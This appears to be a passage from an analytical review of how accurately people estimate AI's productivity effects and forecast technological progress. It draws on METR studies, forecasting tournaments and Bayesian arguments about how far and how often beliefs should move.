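Unfinished jobs can distort the estimate even more. Suppose half of a developer's jobs take one hour by hand and half take five, and AI cuts the time for each by a third. The average should fall from three hours to two. But if she drops the five-hour jobs whenever she has to do them by hand, the average unaided job in the data takes one hour, and AI appears to double the time. Adjusting for how long she predicted each job would take, as the 2025 analysis did, removes some of this distortion. One developer in the follow-up finished none of the jobs that had to be done without AI.

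METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably contributed too, because it gave people less reason to give up a tool they valued.

METR's conclusion that the estimate is too low assumes that developers know which jobs AI helps with most. If they don't, the jobs they held back may be much like the others, and leaving them out may not have lowered the measured saving. METR's earlier trial, in 2025, casts doubt on this assumption, because developers could not tell whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down on average.

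An independent reanalysis of the data that METR released suggests that developers' predictions about particular jobs were somewhat informative. AI saved about 6% of developers' time across the whole follow-up. It saved 12% on jobs where they had predicted it would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This evidence is weak because the analyst tried other ways of dividing the jobs, picked the one-hour cutoff because it gave a larger difference, and did not report how uncertain the figures were. Jobs on which someone expects to save an hour are also long, so the result may only mean that AI helps more with long jobs. The analyst also made a rough correction by assuming that half of the work was missing from the data and that AI helped with it about as much as in the best cases observed. This raised the average saving to 20%.

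If the 18% estimate for returning developers is close to the truth, AI went from slowing them down to speeding them up within a year. Better tools and more practice could both have contributed. A developer who said in both spring 2025 and early 2026 that AI saved her a fifth of her time was probably wrong the first time and probably about right the second.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later METR pilot in which nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Each was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Everyone did the same task, so nobody could keep the tasks they cared about out of the experiment. However, the pilot compares two tools and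 doesn't measure how much faster either is than working without AI.

### What people are reporting when they report a speedup

Surveys usually show larger gains than experiments. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, found that results based on people's perceptions were more positive than objective ones. In *Vibe Coding* (2026), another review, estimates of the gains span about 70 percentage points, with self-reports and vendor figures at the top and independent measurements at the bottom.

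That gap overstates how much people misjudge the tools' effects. Some of the figures describe output and others describe time, so they would differ even if everyone were accurate. Most of the relevant experiments also took place in 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys took place in 2025 or later, when the tools were much better (METR, 2026). METR knew of only one study that had collected estimates and measurements from the same people on the same measure, its own 2025 trial.

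Computer logs don't settle whether people judge their speedup correctly, because they rarely measure productivity directly. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of respondents said that AI tools had raised their productivity. Logs showed that the number of characters typed rose by 587 a month among programmers who used AI and by 75 a month among those who did not. Both results point in the same direction, but more typing can mean more useful work, longer code or more corrections.

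Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower estimates for the increase in the value of their work, with medians of between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. Two of the value questions should have had matching answers, because someone who would have needed two months without AI to produce what she produced last month would have produced half as much in one month without it. But the answers differed noticeably, which suggests that many people did not have a firm estimate to report.

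Speed and value differ because people do different work when they have a new tool. Suppose a researcher spends eight hours a day on data analysis. AI doesn't help with her analysis, but it lets her build an interactive dashboard in half an hour instead of the ten hours it would take by hand. She thinks a dashboard is worth about as much as one hour of analysis, so she never built one before. Now she builds one a day and spends the other seven and a half hours on analysis.

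The work she now does in a day would have taken her 17.5 hours without AI, so she can truthfully say that she is more than twice as fast. But she is no faster at the work she used to do, and the value of her day has risen only about 6%, from 8 hours' worth of analysis to 8.5.

METR (2026) expresses this as an inequality:

speedup on old tasks ≤ increase in value ≤ speedup on new tasks.

The left half holds because she could keep doing her old tasks and use any time she saved to do more of them, so her gain in value must be at least that large. For the right half, suppose she had tried to do her new mix of work without AI. In eight hours she would have completed 8/17.5 of it, or about 46%. She chose to do eight hours of analysis instead, so that analysis must have been worth at least 46% of the new mix. The new mix can therefore be worth at most 17.5/8, or about 2.2, times as much as the old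 one. This assumes that half as much of the same work is worth half as much. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) calls jobs like the dashboard "Cadillac tasks", meaning tasks on which the time saved is far greater than the value gained.

Someone who says "this would have taken me ten hours" may be right about the ten hours and still misjudge how much the tool helps, because she would never have done that work without it. Before asking whether people overestimate a speedup, a researcher has to decide whether they should imagine doing the same work without the tool or the work they would otherwise have done.

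Definitions don't explain all of the large claims. METR examined the seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could find public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions did not fit what it knew of agents' abilities. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the other two. This is a rough check because the reviewers knew what each person had claimed and already doubted such claims.

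The sample probably leans toward enthusiasts. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, a coding agent. Respondents said that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial's participants were different people with different jobs, so both figures may be right, but a memory of how much a tool helped a year ago is even harder to check than an estimate of how much it helps today.

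METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They knew about the 2025 trial and how far off its developers' estimates had been, and METR leans toward thinking this made their own estimates more accurate. It also considers that they may have overcorrected, or that their work may suit AI less well. Unlike the mirror tracers whom the researchers warned, they knew the size of the usual error as well as its direction. Nobody has timed them with and without the tools, so it is not yet known whether their lower figures are more accurate.

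## How accurate are forecasts of a technology's progress and wider effects?

Forecasts of a technology's progress are harder to check than a programmer's estimate of her own speedup, which she can test by timing herself. The outcome may not be known for years, and by then few people remember the forecast. A handful of researchers have checked how old forecasts turned out, and since 2022 several groups have also collected dated forecasts about AI in order to score them.

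### What became of older forecasts

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is one of the earliest checks of such forecasts. It compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so, and specialists predicted their own field no better than other people did.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the year 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts grade the list, and about 45% passed. The forecasts of business computer use and satellite broadcasts to homes were among the best, and the forecast of human hibernation was among the worst.

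Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, thinks they expected at least 90 of the 100 to come true, which would make them badly overconfident. A milder reading is that they gave most of the innovations a 65–90% chance, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations on which they would have accepted even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. At the top of that range, odds of 5 to 1 mean a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the main 100 were likelier than that.

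The 45% figure does not separate forecasts that were wrong only about timing from those that were wrong about the innovation itself. Albright's experts could mark an innovation "not yet", but that still counted against the forecast. Forecasters can be right about what will happen and very wrong about when. In the late 1950s, the computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (Open Philanthropy, 2016), but it took about forty.

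Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span from the predicted year. A forecast for ten years ahead could thus be off by three years in either direction. By this test, 38–39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more. Expert opinion was best at identifying events that did happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at dating them.

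A more lenient test gave a much better result. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, some of them from a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded them, and the average accuracy was 76%. A forecast counted as true if anyone had built and tested the system by 2020, so a weapon that appeared fifteen years early would count as a success here but not in the test that Fye and colleagues used. The graders could also give partial credit, and Kott and Perconti had left out forecasts too vague to judge.

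In all three modern studies, forecasts about computing were more accurate than the rest. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Among the military forecasts, 36 of 38 about sensing, command and electronic warfare were at least half right, compared with 30 of 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright suggests that computing was easier to predict because people could already see in 1967 that computers were steadily becoming cheaper and more capable.

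These percentages leave out the inventions that nobody predicted. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) found that only four of the coming "breakthrough technologies" listed by the magazine *Technology Review* had sales above $10 billion. Eight technologies that the magazine had not predicted also passed $10 billion, three of them with sales above $100 billion. In medicine, *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* (Shekelle and Goldman, 2018) found that 15 of 17 forecasts from 2001 were close to correct or right in direction, but the forecasters had not mentioned three breakthroughs that happened.

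### Amara's law

Many technologists believe that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. This saying is called Amara's law, after Roy Amara, a former president of the think tank Institute for the Future. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, though the writer Matt Ridley says it is unclear when Amara first made it. The computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider had already quoted a similar maxim in 1965, that people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten.

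Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) offers a plausible economic explanation for both halves of the law. Early on, engineers overlook ordinary obstacles, such as purchasing rules, training and staff who like their routines. They may also misjudge what customers want. VideaHealth, whose software finds cavities in X-rays, won over dentists only after it learned that they wanted colored overlays to show to reluctant patients. Over decades, people overlook how the experiments of thousands of firms add up. MP3 compression made it easy to send music over the internet, but at first there were no licenses or payment systems to support legal sales. After the legal fights over the file-sharing service Napster, an observer could reasonably have concluded that people had exaggerated the importance of digital music, but streaming then reorganized the whole industry.

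The statistical evidence gives the law little support. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late. *How predictable is technological progress?*, which extrapolated cost trends for many technologies, found no significant bias at horizons of up to 11 years. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trends implied, the opposite of what the law implies. Kahn and Wiener also expected too much when they looked 33 years ahead. The big markets that *Technology Review* missed fit the law better.

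These studies mostly concern arrival dates and costs, whereas Amara was talking about effects. A technology can arrive on time and then have far larger effects than anyone expected. His saying is also hard to refute because it gives no dates, so its defenders can assign any disappointment to the short run and any success to the long run. Licklider's version does give dates, but it fits recent AI poorly, because even forecasts for a year or two ahead have more often been too low than too high.

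### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast risks to humanity and related developments. Some were experts in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

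Overall, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

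| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecast of 2.3% for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible, and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84. All four results depended on how quickly language models would improve, so they are not independent evidence, and anyone who misjudged that speed was likely to miss all four.

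Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. This is one reason to doubt that either kind of forecaster is better at predicting technology in general.

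Participants did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Yet the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly, but it would have failed on the AI questions. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

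### Forecasting AI in 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, opened a survey about what would happen in 2025. Most of its 421 participants were early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI compared the participants' median forecasts with the results.

| | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
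|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
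| Americans who named computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good except the one for Cybench, which was 20 points too low. Based on the reasons participants gave, Epoch AI thinks some had not extended the existing trend and others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would invite scrutiny.

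The error on revenue was larger, partly because the starting point was wrong. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and the total at the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion. Many participants seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct baseline would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion, which was about 4.8 times that baseline.

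Participants also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering "50%" each time, though three questions are too few to judge the forecasters.

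Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, had the same difficulty with revenue. She wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might go from automating all coding to greatly exceeding human abilities during 2027, with dated figures along the way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had both worked on the scenario, checked its figures for 2025. They gave each prediction a pace, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast as the scenario. The overall pace was about 65%, so progress that the scenario expected in 12 months took about 18. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their estimate to about 75%.

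The predictions behind this single figure varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions into categories before averaging, which gave paces from 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they consider this a worse measure.

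Another large gap was in how much AI was speeding up AI research. It appeared mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025, when the scenario begins. Like the participants who relied on an old revenue figure, they had misjudged the present as well as the future. The programmers in METR's trial would have been a poor source for that estimate, because they thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

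In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who writes about advanced AI, compared 18 months of forecasts by several groups with events up to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected that by the end of the year AI systems would complete tasks that take a human expert three hours with an 80% success rate, but systems reached that level in April.

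The least accurate forecast was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an open problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a prize of a million dollars each. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

According to Todd, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, despite their commercial interest in optimism. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen. Todd also counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, and it was too cautious about revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

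Todd, like most others, underestimated progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but by September 2026 it had scored 94%. He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he did not know whether it would stay fast, he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small gain of two points. If scores rise by doubling, that is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

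### How one year can look both overestimated and underestimated

Forecasts of AI scores on FrontierMath look accurate or inaccurate depending on who made them. The AI Digest's participants predicted 40% for the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. Eight months later, Todd predicted a lower score for a date a year further off, although he was more optimistic than most members of his own forecasting panel. The first forecast alone would suggest that people predict AI well, while the second would suggest that they greatly underestimate it. The AI Digest had recruited its participants through its newsletter and social media, and they were unusually likely to expect fast progress.

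*2025 in AI predictions*, which collected public predictions about that year, reports that most of them overestimated AI. It attributes part of this to a selection effect, because people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect a lot from AI.

Forecasters who pick their own questions may also prefer uncertain and interesting ones, and their success rates then depend on how one counts partial successes. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, graded ten of its predictions from the year before as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its success rate was 20% if partial hits count as failures and 70% if they count as successes.

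The choice of measure can also determine whether forecasts look too high or too low. The AI Digest's participants overrated AI if judged by SWE-bench Verified and public concern about technology, but underrated it if judged by Cybench and revenue. Because benchmark scores must fall between 0% and 100%, a forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low but may be far too high, whereas a forecast of 10% can be at most 10 points too high but may be far too low. Forecasts will therefore tend to be much too low on new, difficult benchmarks and too high on nearly solved ones.

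The scoring date also matters, because forecasts scored before their deadline can look biased towards underestimating progress. Suppose a forecaster predicts the best AI score on ten benchmarks at the end of the year, and five of her predictions will prove too low and five too high. By October, AI has passed three of the low ones, but the high ones cannot be counted as errors yet because AI may still reach them by December. Scoring in October would show three errors, all underestimates, although her predictions have no bias.

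Todd scored the forecasts in October 2026, though many of them were for the end of that year. The early scoring cannot explain why the FrontierMath score was 94% when the forecast was 32%, but it means his count left out some forecasts that will turn out too high. He says his own revenue forecast, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too optimistic. Cotra also scored her 2026 predictions early, by five months and after a similar prompt (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Events had already exceeded several of her predictions, including progress on the length of tasks that AI could complete.

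These effects do not overturn the main finding about AI. The 2022 tournament fixed its questions in advance and included many unrelated to AI, and participants still gave low probabilities to all four AI results. But because of these effects, one list is not a safe basis for saying that people generally overestimate or underestimate new technology.

### Ranges that are too narrow

A forecast can be too confident without being biased in either direction. Carlini asked his readers a series of questions about the future of AI, and for each one they gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Their ranges were narrow and could not all be right.

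Disagreement between forecasts can reveal overprecision before the outcome is known. If three readers predict a benchmark score and their 90% ranges are 10–20%, 35–45% and 70–80%, at most one range can contain the answer. At most a third of the readers will be right, although each claims a 90% chance, so the group must be overprecise. The ranges do not show which readers are overprecise, and one of the three may have good grounds for her forecast.

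Experts have long given overly narrow ranges in their forecasts. In 1959 the mathematician I.J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if people managed it in the period he was considering. That gave a range of about 13 to 30 years, although nobody had any experience of building one.

Forecasts are right more often when given as wide ranges than as single dates. In 2016, researchers asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach a number of milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. Their best guesses were too early for six milestones and too late for six, but Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that events had fallen outside their 90% ranges only once, because AI had not yet beaten people at the video game *Angry Birds*. However, a range can be accurate just because it is very wide, and a forecast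 that something will happen between next year and 2060 gives little help to someone choosing what to study.

The best test of a person's forecasts is whether her ranges are about as wide as her errors. Todd checked five of his formal forecasts this way. Three results fell within his ranges, and two were far above them. Five forecasts are too few to measure calibration, but someone with well-calibrated 90% ranges would miss two or more out of five only about 8% of the time.

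### Capability and effects

People seem to forecast what a technology will be able to do more reliably than what it will change. Wise found that predictions from 1890–1940 about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Similarly, the AI Digest's participants made close forecasts of benchmark results, except for Cybench, but their revenue forecast was about half the actual figure and their forecast of public concern was three times too high.

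Effects are harder to forecast than progress, partly because there are fewer data on them. Epoch AI points out that participants could extrapolate from past benchmark scores but had much less to go on for effects. Effects also depend on more things going as expected. Suppose an analyst predicts that an AI tool will lower her firm's customer support costs within two years. The tool has to become good enough, the firm has to buy it, the staff have to use it, and managers have to reorganize the work so that the time saved lowers costs. If she gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. That is about half the chance she would give if she considered only whether the tool will be good enough.

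From this arithmetic, one would expect effects to arrive later than forecasters think. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, has similarly said that AI models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful as slowly as the skeptics predict. However, AI revenue grew faster than nearly everyone expected. The share of work tasks that people do with AI's help was also higher than most forecasters on Todd's panel had expected, at 5.7% at the end of 2025 compared with a forecast of 4%.

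Revenue and use show how much people want a tool, not how much it helps them. A firm may pay for a tool that its employees overrate, as the programmers in METR's trial overrated theirs. Revenue could therefore exceed forecasts even if productivity gains did not.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. This is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because these quantities usually change slowly and simply predicting no change would also have been right. In 1995, the same method would have correctly predicted the internet's effect on the music business over the next year or two, but not its later effect.

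Success on short-term questions also does not show whose long-term views to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with the risks they expected humanity to face by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. People who had predicted the benchmark scores well were no more or less likely than others to be worried about AI. The tournament's next large group of questions, which includes AI's effects on employment and on the size of the software industry, will not have answers until 2030.

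## When is it reasonable to reverse a strong prediction within months?

Many of the tournament's participants will change their minds before its remaining questions are resolved. We can already judge some of those changes, because probability theory limits how often a careful person's forecasts can swing, whatever the outcome.

### Today's probability is the average of tomorrow's

The designer who thought it 20% likely that a new tool would speed her up can work out, before she times a job, how the result would change her estimate. The job has a 28% chance of going fast (60% of the cases in which the tool helps, plus 20% of those in which it doesn't). If it does, her estimate rises to 43%. If it doesn't, which has a 72% chance, her estimate falls to 11%. Weighted by their chances, the two estimates contribute 12% and 8%, which add up to her current 20%.

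Mathematicians call this the martingale property: today's probability equals the average of one's expected future probabilities. It holds for any kind of evidence, as long as the person follows Bayes' rule. If the designer expected to be at 30% on average after the test, she would already have grounds for saying 30%. She still expects her probability to change, since the test will move it to either 43% or 11%.

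Pruss (2023) points out in *Predictability of future credence changes* that someone who updates this way a finite number of times therefore can't be certain that her probability will ever be higher than it is now, or that it will ever be lower. The exception is evidence that arrives continuously, as in an example from the philosopher Alan Hájek. A cable repairman will come after 8 a.m. and no later than 4 p.m., and the customer thinks morning and afternoon equally likely. However early he arrives, there will be a few moments after 8 when he hasn't come yet, so the customer can be certain in advance that the morning will come to look slightly less likely.

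The property applies to a single, fixed claim. A user's statements in March and June about whether a tool is helping her at the time are two different claims, so the property does not link them. Her prediction in March that the tool will still be wasting her time in December is a single claim, so her probability for it should satisfy the property all year.

### How often a strong prediction may reverse

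Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, and let *r* be the chance that she will ever reach 90% on it. At least 90% of the events on which she reaches 90% will happen, so at least 0.9 × *r* of all the events she starts at 10% must happen. Only 10% of them do, so 0.9 × *r* ≤ 0.1, and *r* is at most one in nine.

In general, a person at probability *p* has at most a *p*/*q* chance of ever reaching a higher probability *q*. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, turns this into the rule of thumb that people should never think it more than 50% likely that their probability will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. The one-in-nine limit on rising from 10% to 90% also applies to falling from 90% to 10%, because the probability that the event won't happen then rises from 10% to 90%. The 50% limit on doubling doesn't apply to halving.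 A person at 10% can have up to a 95% chance of falling to 5%, because a small chance of rising to near 100% is enough to keep the average at 10%.

A calibrated forecaster also has to reverse a minimum share of her strong predictions. If she gives many events a 10% chance, about a tenth of them will happen, and she must end at 100% on those if she eventually learns the answers. A person who makes many predictions at 10% or 90% and never has to reverse one is underconfident. One reversal is therefore only weak evidence that someone forecasts badly.

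The limit is the same over three months as over thirty years, but how much a person can expect to learn in that time depends on the question. Evidence about whether a team will keep using a piece of software arrives within weeks, so reversing that prediction within three months is unremarkable. A person who reverses a prediction about 2050 that quickly has usually either learned more than she expected to or changed her mind on too little evidence.

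Repeated reversals by one person are stronger evidence of poor calibration than a single reversal. If she makes twenty unrelated predictions at 10%, she should expect to reach 90% on about two of them, and the chance of reaching it on six or more is at most about 2%. Reversals count for less when the predictions are related, as with the four AI results in the 2022 tournament. For example, one good new agent could overturn every prediction that assumed agents would stay unreliable.

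The same reasoning applies to crowds. If a thousand people each give 10% to the same event and all see the same news, there may be a one-in-nine chance that they all reverse together, so their reversal is about as surprising as one person's. If their predictions were about unrelated things, at most about 111 should reverse, and 300 reversals would show that many of them had been overconfident. Public stories can't show whether people were overconfident, because those who change their minds are more likely to write about it. A thousand calibrated people could produce a hundred accounts of a dramatic change of mind, while the other nine hundred would have no change to describe.

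### Movement and uncertainty

The limit on a single reversal is too crude for people who change their minds more than once. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) compares how much a person's beliefs move over a series of forecasts with how much her uncertainty falls. Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability over time. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%, and is zero when a person is sure. It is also the Brier score that a forecaster expects if she says what she believes. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a person who follows Bayes' rule must, on average, have exactly as much belief movement as uncertainty reduction. So someone who keeps changing her mind without growing surer is probably reacting to noise.

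The proof takes one line of algebra and the martingale property. If a person moves from *p* to *q*, then

movement − uncertainty reduction = (*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

She already knows *p*, and the average of *q* is *p*, so the average of the right-hand side is zero. The same holds for every later step, and so for the whole series. If the question ends with a definite answer, the final uncertainty is zero, so the expected total movement equals the initial uncertainty.

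Their 2019 manuscript of the paper illustrates this with someone who watches two fair coins land one after the other and forecasts whether both will be heads.

| Coins | Her probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

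Each row is equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. The uncertainty at the start was 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 3/16. Starting from 25%, any other way of learning the answer has the same average movement.

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that her team will adopt a new tool this year. A good demonstration raises her estimate to 80%, a bad week lowers it to 30%, and a new version raises it to 90%. The team then adopts the tool, which brings her estimate to 100%. Her movement, the sum of the squared changes, is 0.6² + 0.5² + 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.98. Her initial uncertainty was 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so she moved about six times as much as she should have expected to.

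One such series does not prove that she updates badly. If she updates well, her movement should average 0.16, and because movement is never negative, it can reach 0.98 at most 16% of the time. The limits on single reversals give a much smaller figure. She had at most a 1/4 chance of rising from 20% to 80%, then at most 2/7 of falling to 30%, then at most 1/3 of rising to 90%, and these multiply to 1 in 42. But that figure makes her year look more unusual than it was, because it covers only these turning points, which were chosen after the fact, and many other series are just as jagged. If she did the same on three unrelated questions, though, even the 16% limit would imply that someone who updates well had less than a 0.5% chance of doing so.

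A person who starts at 50% has more uncertainty to resolve, so her prediction can reasonably move more. Augenblick and Rabin prove that its movement should exceed 2.07 less than 5% of the time. They believe the true threshold is about 1.31, which four swings between 20% and 80% would exceed. The threshold is lower with ordinary evidence, at about 0.65 in their simulation of a long run of moderately informative signals.

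A long run of small swings should also be rare. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated that someone who gives an event a 20% probability should expect less than a 0.5% chance of moving to 30% and back ten times.

### How much forecasters move in practice

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to a forecasting tournament on world politics that ran from 2011 to 2014, with 3,408 forecasters and 291 questions. The average forecaster answered 55 questions and made 119 forecasts. The forecasters' movement was 20% greater than their uncertainty reduction. For a question that starts at 50%, the excess is equivalent to one needless change of 16 points and back again.

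About 64% of the forecasters revised their forecasts too much, and they did so consistently. Among those who forecast more often than average, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Careless typing or rounding is an unlikely cause, because to produce the whole excess, reported forecasts would have had to differ from real beliefs by typically 13 percentage points when those beliefs were near 50%.

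This is probably a low estimate for people in general. The organizers recruited through professional societies, research centers and alumni associations, and when they opened the tournament to the public in a later year, excess movement was higher. But they paid people for taking part, not for accuracy, and encouraged frequent updates, which may have led some to change their forecasts unnecessarily. On Betfair, an exchange where people bet against one another on sports matches, prices moved only about 1% too much once the researchers removed very small trades.

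An excess of a fifth is modest, and most changes of mind in the tournament were about as large as learning requires. The figure is also weak evidence about strong predictions in particular, because it averages over every forecast, and a forecaster who overreacts to some news and underreacts to other news can have an excess of zero.

### Errors that produce too much movement or too little

Augenblick and Rabin link four common errors to the test by adding two weights to Bayes' rule:

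new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β.

Both weights are 1 for someone who updates correctly. A person with α below 1 gives too little weight to what she already knew, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. If α is above 1, she gives it too much, which the paper treats as a form of confirmation bias. She overreacts to new evidence if β is above 1 and underreacts if β is below 1.

The table shows a person who starts at 20% and sees one piece of evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, or the reverse.

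| Error | After evidence for the claim | After evidence against it | Movement compared with uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% | Equal on average |
| Base-rate neglect (α = ½) | 67% | 11% | Too much |
| Overreaction (β = 2) | 80% | 2% | Too much |
| Confirmation bias (α = 2) | 20% | 2% | Too little |
| Underreaction (β = ½) | 33% | 11% | Too little |

Slight base-rate neglect has a large effect over time, because the person discounts her earlier knowledge at every step. In a simulation with twenty pieces of evidence, an α of 0.95 produced 14% too much movement and an α of 0.85 produced 66% too much. Overreaction with a β of 1.15 produced 16% too much. The tournament's 20% excess could come from either error, and the total alone is not enough to tell which.

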